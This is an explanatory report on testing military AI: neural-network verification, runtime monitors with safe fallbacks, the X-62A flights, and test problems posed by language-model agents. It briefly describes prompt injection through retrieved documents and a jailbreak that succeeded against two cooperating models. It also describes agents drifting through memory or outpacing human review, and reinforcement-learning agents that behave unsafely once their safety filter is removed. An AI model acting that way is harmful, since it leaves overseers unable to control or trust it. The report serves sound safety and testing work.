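*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that a neural network, apart from its activation functions, consists of linear equations, which standard methods solve easily. A ReLU activation function is harder to handle because it is active when its input is positive, passing the number on, and inactive when its input is negative, giving zero. If the bounds show that a unit is always active or always inactive in the region, the program can replace it with a linear equation. Otherwise the unit is undecided, and the program may have to examine both cases.

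A network with n undecided units can have up to 2^n combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for the 300 units in an ACAS Xu network. Reluplex avoided most of these by splitting a unit into cases only after several other attempts to settle it had failed. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the units settled the rest. Even so, the 41 proofs in the top row needed 1.5 million splits. Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids very long searches in the worst case.

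A smaller region of inputs usually leaves fewer units undecided. If the heading error in the two-neuron example ranges only from 2 to 10 degrees, h₁ is always active and h₂ is always inactive, so the proof needs no splits.

How a network is built also affects how hard it is to verify, even when its behaviour stays the same. One set of problems in the 2026 competition comes from ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that more of its units are undecided but its output is the same for every input. This makes the network harder to verify. No flight trial could distinguish the two versions, but the rewritten one has a larger test burden if a proof is required.

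Developers can make proofs easier during training. One way is to add a penalty for undecided units, so that a unit whose input ranges from −1 to 5 might move to a range of 1 to 6. Another is to train the network for tight bounds. For each training image, the developers choose a region, such as every version of the image in which no pixel value changes by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. They then calculate interval bounds on the network's scores. If the lowest possible score for "tank" is above the highest possible score for every other label, the network labels every image in that region a tank. In a basic version of the method, training minimises

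κ × error on the original image + (1 − κ) × error at the worst scores the bounds allow

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. The bounds never understate the worst case, so reducing the second error also limits the real one. Training also favours weights that keep the intervals narrow, which makes the later proof shorter. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that methods based on intervals currently give the best results, even though intervals are a fairly loose kind of bound.

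### The cost in accuracy

Researchers call this approach certified training. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the resulting networks generally perform far worse on unaltered inputs than conventionally trained ones. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six recent networks, each checked on 10,000 test images with up to 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. "Proved" is the share of images that the network labels correctly under every permitted change.

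| Images | Permitted change per pixel value (scale 0 to 255) | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

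Training the standard CIFAR-10 network to withstand changes of 8 instead of 2 lowers its ordinary accuracy by 26 percentage points. Both changes are slight compared with the effect of dusk or snow on a photograph. None of these networks comes close to meeting the requirement set for the tank recogniser in earlier sections, which was fewer than one error in 100.

The top two rows of the table show a trade-off between performance and testability. The wide network is 1.8 percentage points more accurate than the standard one, but the share of its images that the program proved correct was 5.8 points lower, and the program timed out on more than twice as many. If all the images that timed out were safe, the wide network would reach 74.6 per cent and the standard one 72.6 per cent. The wide network may therefore be more robust, but its developers could not prove it in the time allowed.

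A single pair of figures for accuracy and provable robustness can also mislead a buyer, because developers can trade one for the other by adjusting their training settings. Kaulen and colleagues searched these settings automatically and plotted the best combinations they found for each method. Many of these combinations beat the published results, and recent progress looked much smaller than earlier papers had claimed, especially for larger changes to the image. Among the methods, SABR generally did best where ordinary accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees. A programme considering certified training should therefore ask vendors for results across the full range of trade-offs.

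### How large can the network be?

The July 2026 competition provides the most recent evidence of what verification programs can handle. The table shows how many questions the best program answered in four of the competition's problem sets, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
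| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Generating an image of a vehicle at a set distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Labelling small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

There is no single limit on the size of network whose behaviour can be proved. The largest image generators have many more parameters than the CIFAR-100 networks, but only five numbers vary. The programs can do slightly better than the CIFAR-100 result suggests, because the team behind the winning program, which supplied this set of problems, had removed the easiest images and allowed only 100 seconds for each of the rest.

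The networks that predict the remaining life of components are probably the most relevant to ordinary military work. Collins Aerospace supplied them, along with properties that maintenance engineers can easily understand. One type of property requires the prediction to stay within a given range when the sensor readings are within given ranges. Seven programs answered all 62 questions.

With 100 million parameters, the drone's tank recogniser would be about 26 times the size of the largest CIFAR-100 network, and a high-definition colour frame contains about 2,000 times as many input values as a CIFAR-100 image. Transformers are even harder to verify. For one set of problems, researchers had to shrink image-recognition transformers to fewer than 80,000 parameters.

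Verification programs also make mistakes. In the competition's main track, the organisers penalised one program 94 times and another 58 times for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. The winner had one penalty and the runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that separate software can check. Until then, a military project could reduce the risk of error by running two independently written programs on the same network.

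The proof also has to apply to the software that runs on the aircraft. Ladner and colleagues warn that when an input lies very close to the boundary of a property, small differences in how computers round numbers can change the result. Compressing a network changes it much more than these rounding differences do, so engineers would have to repeat the proof on the compressed version.

### Properties that nobody can write down

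The main objection to formal verification is that a proof covers only properties that engineers can specify. "Never commands a turn above 3 degrees per second" is easy to specify because it sets a numerical limit on a numerical output for every possible input. To specify "recognises a tank", engineers would have to define the set of all pixel grids that show a tank. Nobody knows how to write that definition, and if someone did, it could replace the neural network as the recogniser.

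Engineers therefore usually prove something weaker, that the label stays the same when the pixels of a particular photograph change slightly. This helps defend against an enemy who makes tiny changes to an image, but it shows only that the answers are consistent, so a network that detects churned mud instead of tanks could pass, as it could with the rotation test. The photographs the drone takes on its next patrol will also differ from the ones used in the proofs by more than the small changes the proofs cover, so testers have to use statistics to judge how well the network will label them.

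Some researchers describe the region in physical terms by placing an image generator in front of the network. One of the competition's problem sets involves a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The generator draws the images from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two that represent the surroundings. A similar generator for the drone could draw a tank at any distance from 500 to 600 metres, and engineers could try to prove that the recogniser finds it at all of them. But the proof would cover only images the generator can draw, so it would not apply to snow if the generator had never learned to draw it. Another problem set uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room to calculate how the image changes as a camera moves. The movements it covers can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

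Even a property written entirely in numbers can be wrong. In the ACAS Xu study, 35 of 36 networks violated the rule that "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, so one that had just advised a turn might advise it again. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable. That judgement may well have been right, but programme staff under pressure could dismiss an inconvenient counterexample in the same way. Test staff can guard against this by agreeing in advance who may change a property and recording the reason for each change.

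A list of correct properties can also be incomplete. Proving all ten properties for ACAS Xu would not prove that two aircraft never collide, because that also depends on how they move after receiving the advice. The 2026 competition includes small control problems that incorporate a model of the system's motion. Three programs answered all 12, proving six properties and finding violations of the other six. These systems have only two to six state variables, and each proof applies to the real system only to the extent that the model of its motion is accurate.

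A programme that only needs to limit the turn rate may not need a proof about the network. One line of ordinary code can cap the command at 3 degrees per second, whatever the network produces, and testers can check that line instead. A proof is more useful when the right output depends on the situation. For example, one of the ACAS Xu properties requires a strong right turn when an intruder is close and approaching from the left, and a cap cannot ensure that.

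The designers of the reconnaissance drone could use proofs for part of the system if they built separate networks for recognition and steering. The steering network could be small, with a handful of inputs in metres and degrees, but the recognition network would still need trials. They would have to choose this design early. If they first trained one large network to turn camera images directly into steering commands, they would have to split it and retrain both parts before attempting a proof, and the original trial results would no longer apply.

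## Does a monitor with a safe fallback make a system easier to test?

A line of code can cap a drone's turn rate, but many safety limits depend on the situation. Runtime assurance enforces these limits with a monitor that hands control to a simpler, trusted component before the neural network can do something unsafe.

Runtime assurance can make it easier to show that a drone is safe, because testers can concentrate on the monitor and the fallback, which are usually much simpler than the network. But showing how well the drone does its job becomes harder, since the results depend on several components and how they interact. Whether runtime assurance reduces the total amount of testing depends largely on whether the monitor and the network tend to fail in the same situations.

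### How the monitor decides

Fighter aircraft already use a version of this design with human pilots. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that flying into the ground is the leading cause of deaths in F-16s. An automatic system therefore compares the aircraft's path with the terrain, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Otherwise, the pilot flies normally.

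With a learned model in the pilot's place, engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture, after a design that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute described in 1996. If the drone's steering network is the high-performing component, the fallback could be a slow, rule-based controller that levels off and turns away from danger. The monitor applies one rule:

command = the network's command, if the state it leads to is in the safe set; otherwise, the fallback's command

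The safe set is smaller than the set of permitted states because it excludes permitted states from which the system may be unable to avoid breaking a limit. A drone 10 metres from a boundary it must not cross has broken no limit, but if it is flying towards the boundary at 30 metres per second, it may be unable to stop or turn away in time.

Engineers can define the safe set in advance with a formula, or the monitor can work it out in flight by simulating what the fallback would do next. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, used the second method on a simulated pendulum that a network had to keep upright. The pendulum must not lean more than 1 radian (about 57 degrees), and the network issues a command every 0.05 seconds. Suppose, with invented starting values, that the pendulum is leaning 0.8 radians and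 falling outwards at 1 radian per second. The network's next command would push it further out with a third of the available torque. With the study's equations, the decision goes as follows:

1. The monitor calculates where the command would take the pendulum. After 0.05 seconds it would lean 0.91 radians, which is within the limit.
2. The monitor then simulates the fallback taking over from that point, for up to 100 more steps. The lean reaches 0.99 radians after one step and 1.02 after two, which breaks the limit.
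3. The monitor rejects the network's command and the fallback acts immediately. The lean peaks at about 0.82 radians and the pendulum swings back.

A monitor that checked only the next step would have accepted the command, and the fallback would have taken over too late. On real hardware, the monitor would have to finish its calculations before the next command was due.

The result is also only as reliable as the equations used to model the system. Singletary and colleagues built a safety filter for a jet using a model of the aircraft that left out wind. In one flight test the filter never commanded more than the permitted 4 g, but the aircraft exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because it responded with a slight delay.

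The Guardrails filter blends the network's commands with the fallback's instead of switching abruptly between them. A number between 0 and 1 sets the fallback's share of control, which rises as the aircraft approaches the edge of the safe set. Blending is smoother for a pilot, but testers have to check the mixtures as well as the two components. For example, if the network steers left around a tree and the fallback steers right, an equal mixture of the two commands flies the aircraft straight into it.

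### What gets past the monitor

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the drone's network does something dangerous on 1 flight in 100, and that the monitor misses 1 in 50 of these errors. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the share of flights with an uncorrected error is

1/100 × 1/50 = 1/5,000

The monitor also raises false alarms. Say the network completes 94 per cent of its patrols and the fallback 82 per cent. If false alarms hand 5 per cent of patrols to the fallback, the success rate becomes

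0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 82% = 93.4%

The buyer gives up 0.6 percentage points of performance and gets 50 times fewer uncorrected errors. The fallback may recover some of the lost performance by completing flights on which the monitor catches a real error. These are about 1 per cent of flights, so if the fallback completed 82 per cent of them, it would add about 0.8 points. But they are probably harder than average, so it may complete far fewer.

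The figure of 1 in 5,000 is much less certain than it looks. Engineers usually have to measure a monitor's miss rate on faults they have planted, because the network's own errors are rare. The multiplication is valid only if the monitor misses the network's own errors as often as it misses planted faults. Suppose half of the network's dangerous errors happen over snow, and the monitor misses half of those and 1 in 50 of the rest. It then misses 26 per cent overall, and an uncorrected error occurs on about 1 flight in 385.

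Such overlaps are likely because the monitor may use the same camera as the network, or its developers may have tuned it on the same images. If a drone wrongly calculates that it is 40 metres outside its patrol area, a boundary monitor that relies on the same calculation can make the same error. Designers can reduce this risk by giving the monitor its own sensors, though these add weight and use more power.

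Independence also accounts for nearly all of the reduction in tests. By the zero-failure formula, testers need 14,978 flights without an uncorrected error to show directly, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate of such errors is below 1 in 5,000. If they test the parts separately, they need 299 clean flights for the network and 149 planted faults, all caught, for the monitor, or 448 trials in total. (The confidence that both claims are true may be as low as 90 per cent, because each is shown separately at 95 per cent.) Testing the monitor on 149 of the network's own errors instead would take about 14,900 flights, because only 1 in 100 contains an error. The design therefore greatly reduces the number of tests only if testers can justify treating planted faults as equivalent to real ones.

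### The additional tests

The Department of Defense suggests that a monitor might check whether the system's current state was rare in training, whether the input or output lies outside the range seen in training, and whether a very small change in the input would sharply alter the output. Building a monitor that checks these accurately may require the results of developmental testing, so testers may have to study the network closely before the monitor exists.

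Once it does exist, they have at least five things to check:

| Item | What testers need to show | Example of a fault in the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | It recognises in real time when the network is unreliable | It recognises a dangerous turn only after the turn has begun |
| Fallback | It works in the conditions in which it takes over | It needs satellite navigation, but takes over when jamming has blocked the signal |
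| Interfaces | The components exchange correct and current data | At 30 metres per second, a position half a second old is wrong by 15 metres |
| Switching | Control passes promptly and smoothly in both directions | The fallback takes over in a steep bank and the drone stalls |
| Safety boundary | The limits match what the real vehicle can do | The boundary allows for a turn in still air, but not in a tailwind |

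The department's guidebook on autonomous systems describes the safety boundary as a significant challenge because it has many dimensions and the monitor must check it in real time. A boundary for one drone may involve position, speed, height, bank angle, wind and battery charge. The fallback takes over too late if the boundary is too loose, while a boundary that is too tight causes frequent false alarms and keeps the drone under the weaker controller for much of its time.

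Components that work separately can also behave badly together. For instance, the network might steer towards a tank just outside the patrol area until the fallback turned the drone around. The network would then regain control and steer back, and the cycle could repeat until the battery ran out. Neither component would have broken a rule, and testing either one alone would not reveal the problem.

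When the fallback is a person, testers have to measure that person's attention and workload. Suppose a recogniser classifies 1,000 objects an hour and its monitor refers 6 per cent of them to an analyst. If each takes a minute to check, checking fills the analyst's whole hour. If the monitor referred only one object a day, the analyst might be too bored to check it properly. The department warns that human monitoring has to remain effective under fatigue, heavy workload and boredom.

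The department describes the choice as one between a system of systems and a standalone system, both hard to test. It adds that runtime assurance may make it harder to find the cause of poor performance and to verify worst-case behaviour. The later guidebook on autonomous systems is more favourable and recommends runtime assurance as a test method, because a reliable fallback lets testers try riskier manoeuvres and recover the vehicle when something goes wrong. The monitor can also supervise any algorithm that fits its interface, so a programme may be able to keep it when the network changes.

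The two guidebooks are compatible if one treats safety and performance as separate claims. Runtime assurance probably reduces the testing needed to show that a drone stays inside its patrol area, because engineers can write the limit in numbers and build a simple controller that respects it. It probably increases the testing needed to show that the drone finds tanks. It also offers little help with the tank recogniser itself, because nobody has a simpler, trusted component that can tell whether the recogniser is right. If testers use a monitor to protect a prototype but the fielded drone lacks one, they have tested a different system from the one in use.

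### Training a network with a safety filter

Developers can also use the monitor and fallback, together called a safety filter, while training a network. This prevents crashes, but the network may come to rely on the filter and behave unsafely without it.

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 reinforcement-learning agents, each a small network, on the pendulum and two simulated spacecraft-docking tasks. In the docking tasks, the agent started 100 to 150 metres from another spacecraft and had to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft got closer. The researchers repeated each training arrangement with ten random starting points, then ran each trained agent 100 times with the filter and 100 times without. The table shows success rates for one learning algorithm, PPO, and one type of switching filter. In half the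 arrangements, the agent lost points whenever the filter intervened.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | yes | 89% | 92% |

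On the two-dimensional task, agents trained without a penalty succeeded 92 per cent of the time with the filter and 34 per cent without it. The penalty narrowed the gap but did not remove it. Agents trained in the same way also varied widely, so a vendor cannot rule out that a network depends on the filter by pointing to an earlier network from the same process.

Success rates can also hide an agent's dependence on the filter. In tests of another type of filter, which used a predefined safe set, agents trained without a penalty docked 85 per cent of the time with the filter and 83 per cent without it. But without it, they committed an average of 155 safety violations in runs of about 230 time steps. Agents trained with the penalty averaged just over one violation in runs of about 700 steps. Testers therefore need to count interventions and violations as well as completed missions.

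The worst results came from a method that taught agents to copy the filter's corrections. On the pendulum, PPO agents trained this way lasted the full 200 steps with the filter, which intervened about 28 times per run, but lasted 65 steps on average without it. Agents succeeded most consistently when they trained without the filter and were penalised for breaking the safety limits. Hamilton and colleagues recommend the filter with a penalty when training itself has to be safe, as it does on a real vehicle.

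*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports results more favourable to filters. Its controllers for a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a quadrotor also learned how long they could wait between commands. With the safety filter and its penalty disabled, the average interval between commands fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on the pendulum and from 0.308 to 0.167 on the cart. Control of the cart and the quadrotor also became much less precise. However, the experiment removed the filter and the penalty together, so it cannot show which of them had helped. Hamilton and colleagues' results suggest that the penalty may account for much of the benefit.

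If a network trained with a filter comes to depend on it, and attempts something dangerous on 1 flight in 10 instead of 1 in 100, the monitor in the earlier calculation lets an error through on 1 flight in 500 instead of 1 in 5,000. Testers could detect this with little effort by running the network in simulation with the filter switched off, but the contract has to give them a way to do so.

### The X-62A test aircraft

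The best-known flights by an AI pilot trained with machine learning were in the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme used the aircraft to find out whether pilots could trust AI in dogfights. In an earlier simulator contest, an AI agent beat a human pilot in all five matches, but The Washington Times (2024) reports that its developers had not yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

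Developers first loaded their AI agents into the X-62A in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights up to September 2023, when the aircraft first flew against a crewed F-16. Some of the earlier flights used simulated adversaries and weapons.

The learned pilot flew under several limits. The team wrote safety rules into its software and added fail-safes (Breaking Defense, 2024). Two human pilots stayed in the cockpit as a fallback. They had a switch to turn the AI off but never had to take over, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*. Against the crewed F-16, the team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose engagements. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

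Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers updated the software overnight and flew the new version the next morning. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights. This pace was probably acceptable because safety pilots could take over whichever version was flying.

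The flights showed that a learned pilot could control a full-sized fighter in close manoeuvres under supervision. DARPA also says that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. But the flights give little statistical evidence of reliability. If all 21 had used the same software in comparable conditions, the absence of takeovers would show only that a takeover would be needed on fewer than about 13 per cent of flights. Because the software kept changing, the flights show even less about the final version.

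The X-62A tests are also weak evidence of combat performance. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory said which aircraft won. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face contested environments and uncooperative opponents. A learned pilot that receives accurate data about its opponent's position avoids the perception problems that make the tank recogniser hard to test.

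In September 2024 the Guardrails team used the same aircraft to test an automatic filter. The team flew 14 test points in five flights, with a human pilot trying to break the limits. In one test the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend below a floor of 18,700 feet. The filter kept the aircraft between them and left the pilot partial control throughout. In another test the pilot flew towards an invisible boundary, and the filter turned the aircraft parallel to it. The pilot then tried to roll towards the boundary for about 25 seconds, but the filter already had almost complete control.

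Singletary and colleagues report that all 14 tests succeeded, apart from the small excesses in g-force. A hostile human pilot tests a filter hard, but a network may produce commands that no person would think of trying, and the 2024 flights did not include a learned pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a safety filter around a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. The filter's designers prevented violations by tuning its parameters, so testers would need to check that the same settings worked in flight.

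A flight test of a neural network with a runtime monitor would still need other safeguards. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analysed the hazards of a planned test in which a network would fly as wingman to another aircraft and a monitor would prevent collisions. The plan still called for a safety pilot, extra space between the aircraft, and scenarios that the team had prepared in advance and tried in simulation.

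The US Air Force intends to fly uncrewed jets, called collaborative combat aircraft, alongside crewed fighters. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* describes plans for more than 1,000 of them and argues that testing on the X-62A would be too slow and expensive to support a fleet of that size. Because these jets would have no safety pilot on board, testers would have to show that an automatic fallback or a remote operator could do the safety pilot's job.

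### Modular and end-to-end designs

Runtime assurance divides a system into parts that testers can examine separately. Designers can divide the whole drone in the same way. In a modular design, one component recognises vehicles, another estimates position, a third plans the route and a fourth steers. In an end-to-end design, a single network turns camera images directly into steering commands.

A monitor can limit the commands of both modular and end-to-end designs, because it can check a command without information about how it was produced. But it can check more in a modular design. If the recogniser reports a tank 500 metres away and the next frame puts it at 900, a monitor can reject the second figure as physically impossible. An end-to-end network may never produce a readable distance for the monitor to check.

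Modules also help testers trace failures. If a system needs three components to work and each succeeds 98 per cent of the time, the system succeeds about 94 per cent of the time, assuming independent failures. Testers can measure each component to find out which one to improve. If an end-to-end network has the same success rate, they may know only that it failed on about 6 per cent of flights.

The end-to-end network may perform better, however, because a modular design discards information at each interface. If a recogniser passes on only "tank, 93 per cent", the route planner does not receive the information that trees hide half the vehicle and that a view from the east would show whether it is a tank. An end-to-end network could learn to use such details.

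American law requires major defence programmes to use a modular open systems approach, and the Department of Defense prefers it for open systems generally. Major components connect through published, government-owned interfaces so that programmes can replace each component separately. These interfaces can include built-in connections for recording equipment, and they let testers reuse test tools and compare competing components in the same position. The department lists significant cost savings among the benefits but gives no figure for the reduction in testing.

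Its guidebook on autonomous systems also warns of hidden coupling, in which components depend on one another in ways that the interfaces do not show. Suppose the recogniser always places tanks 5 metres too far north, and engineers have unknowingly tuned the route planner to compensate. If they correct the recogniser, the planner will start to miss. The corrected recogniser passes its own tests, and only a test of the whole drone exposes the fault. Even with open interfaces, engineers still need to test the whole system after changing a component.

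Code isolation, which keeps the learned model separate from the safety-critical monitor and fallback, is supposed to reduce testing. Engineers can then retrain the model without changing the software that keeps the drone safe, so they may need only limited safety tests. They still have to measure the new model's performance, and tests of the monitor should include the new model's own mistakes.

The X-62A's engineers were changing flight-critical software, for which the department recommends full testing, so code isolation would not have justified lighter tests of those changes. A programme that wants to update a learned pilot overnight without a person on board would need to keep the learned pilot outside the flight-critical software and show that the monitor and fallback can contain whatever the new version does.

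## What changes when the system is built on a large language model?

The X-62A's engineers wrote their own overnight updates and knew what had changed. A headquarters that builds a planning tool on a commercial large language model has much less control over the model. The vendor designed it before anyone in the armed forces wrote a requirement for it, and may replace it with a new version at any time. The same model can summarise a logistics report or propose a strike plan.

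Building on a large language model reverses the usual order of work. For the tank recogniser, the buyer states what the drone must recognise, developers train a network for that purpose, and testers check it against the requirement. With a language model, the buyer starts from a finished network and looks for uses. The remaining design choices mostly concern what surrounds the model: the tools it may call, what it may keep in memory, the tasks it is given and how the computers run it.

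American military purchases of AI have outpaced the rules for testing it. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026). Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said the 2025 contracts allowed much less time than testing and risk assessment typically take. The problem gets worse if the Pentagon wants each new model in use within 30 days of its release.

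The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled systems. It covers supervised learning, so it applies to the tank recogniser. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, which includes language models, until test procedures for them mature. The department appears not to have issued a successor by early October 2026.

The manual's rule on test data would be hard to extend to language models. It requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that doesn't overlap with the training data and that the developers never see. Few vendors of language models list everything in their training data, so testers usually can't check for overlap. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, running the test also reveals the questions to the vendor.

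### Eight assumptions behind ordinary testing

Many planned military uses involve agents, which are language models with a memory, tools such as databases and sensors, and a control loop that lets them take many steps towards a goal. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

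Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, ask whether existing methods can support such promises. They extracted 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified the assumptions behind each practice about the system under test. They found eight assumptions, all of which hold less well for agents.

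| What testers ordinarily assume | How an agent can undermine it |
|---|---|
| They can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | It puts together new combinations of actions as it works |
| They can specify the inputs in advance | It chooses which sources to query |
| The set of connected tools and platforms is fixed | The set can grow after testing |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from one stable process | Small early differences grow over many steps |
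| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes while the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | It reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Agents send one another free text that they write as they run |
| A person can understand the system and intervene in time | It may act faster, and on more things at once, than a person can follow |

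Richard and colleagues inferred these problems from descriptions of agents and test methods, and ran no trials. They relied on public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. Some are older than language models, since any system that learns in service can change until its test results no longer apply. But an agent may break all eight assumptions at once. Designers can restore some of them by giving the agent less freedom, as four of the paper's scenarios show.

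#### Inputs

An agent maintains a picture of the ships and aircraft around a naval task group. It judges where the picture has gaps and queries the radar, aircraft or allied network it expects to fill them. Testers may want to know how well the agent works in fog. If it responds to fog by querying sonar more often, both the weather and the data it receives have changed, and testers cannot easily tell which made the picture worse. The agent also decides what counts as a gap, so it will not query any source about a gap it misses.

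Designers can largely restore this assumption by making the agent query the same sources on a fixed schedule and using the language model only to combine the answers. The navy would then miss any contact that a well-chosen extra query would have found. A less restrictive design lets the agent choose from a fixed list of sources and records the source, time and content of every answer, so that testers can replay a run with the same answers.

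Neither design makes the content safe. A language model receives both data and instructions as text, so it may treat a sentence in a retrieved document as an instruction. Checks on format and range, which work well for radar readings, will not detect this.

#### Memory

The same agent keeps its record of the situation from one watch to the next. The officer who takes over inherits a mix of observations and the agent's inferences, with nothing to distinguish them. Suppose that at 2 a.m. the agent infers from two sharp turns that a fishing boat is scouting for the enemy. By 8 a.m. its memory may simply list the boat as an enemy scout, and its later advice may depend on that entry. Nothing prompts a retest, because nobody has changed the software.

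Freezing the memory would defeat the purpose of the tool. Designers could instead keep the observations, with their sources, and delete the inferences at every change of watch. Each watch would then start from a state that testers could recreate, but the agent would have to repeat some of its reasoning.

Another option is to keep a frozen copy of the agent from when it passed its trials, and run a sample of live inputs through both the copy and the fielded agent. If their answers diverge, the fielded agent's memory has probably changed its behaviour. The comparison does not show which answer is right, because the fielded agent may have better information.

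Memory also affects how trials are counted, because an agent's trials are not independent if it remembers earlier ones. Wiping the memory between trials solves this, but the results then describe only a newly started agent. If the navy plans to run the agent for weeks without a reset, some trials need to start with weeks of accumulated memory.

#### Actions

Another agent recommends how to allocate units across a theatre of war. In the scenario, it proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas and, an hour before the main attack begins, reassigning the unit that screens it. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both under "reassign a unit" and might test only the harmless one.

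There are too many possible actions to list. With 40 units and 10 tasks, there are 360 ways to reassign one unit, 63,180 to reassign two, and about 7.2 million to reassign three. But a designer can write a rule about the result, such as "the main attack must have a screening unit at all times", and have ordinary code check every proposal before it takes effect. Like the safety monitors for aircraft, this code protects only against dangers that someone thought to write a rule for.

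The designer can also restrict the agent's tools so that it can draft recommendations but only an officer can issue orders. This restores control only if the officer has time to consider each recommendation. At 200 recommendations an hour, the officer has 18 seconds for each. Richard and colleagues suggest recording how often officers reject recommendations, and why, because near-universal approval means that the agent is in effect making the decisions.

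#### Teams of agents

A planning agent divides its work among three other agents that handle supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each may return a sound plan, but the three plans may assume different troop positions and timetables. Staff officers used to find such contradictions by talking to one another. Testing each agent separately cannot reveal them, because they appear only when the planning agent combines the plans.

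A designer can replace free text with a form that has fields for the date, the troop positions and the version of the map, and reject plans whose fields disagree. This check will still miss contradictions about anything that doesn't have a field. A single agent doesn't have to communicate with other agents, but it can also contradict itself.

Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which a malicious user got unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time from two models working together, but less than 3 per cent of the time from either model alone. The experiment involved a deliberate attack and did not use a command system, but it shows that two models that pass tests separately can fail together. They also cite a finding that seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had effects smaller than the variation between runs. Testers therefore need many runs to compare designs. For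 an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80 and 84 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, they would need about 1,450 runs of each design.

#### How far narrowing can go

Designers have the most control over inputs and tools, so they can restore the assumptions about those most fully. Objectives are harder to control. If an agent moves a convoy down its list of priorities, it may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and the output looks the same either way. Requiring the agent to ask before changing priorities would help, but would cause more interruptions.

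Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence cannot support a broad claim that an agent works, but that testers may be able to support a narrower claim, such as that the agent is fit for one advisory role under stated conditions. Developers of self-driving cars similarly limit a car to certain roads, speeds and weather. Wartime conditions are harder to state in advance, and an enemy will try to push the system outside them.

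### Repeatability as a design choice

In another of the paper's scenarios, two staffs give a planning agent the same problem and get different plans, though neither has made a mistake. If two runs have a 99 per cent chance of agreeing at each step, they will agree through all 50 steps of a task only about 60 per cent of the time. Designers can remove part of this variation if they accept a slower system.

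A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually uses those probabilities to pick one at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the software always take the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), researchers sent one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 answers included 80 different versions. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

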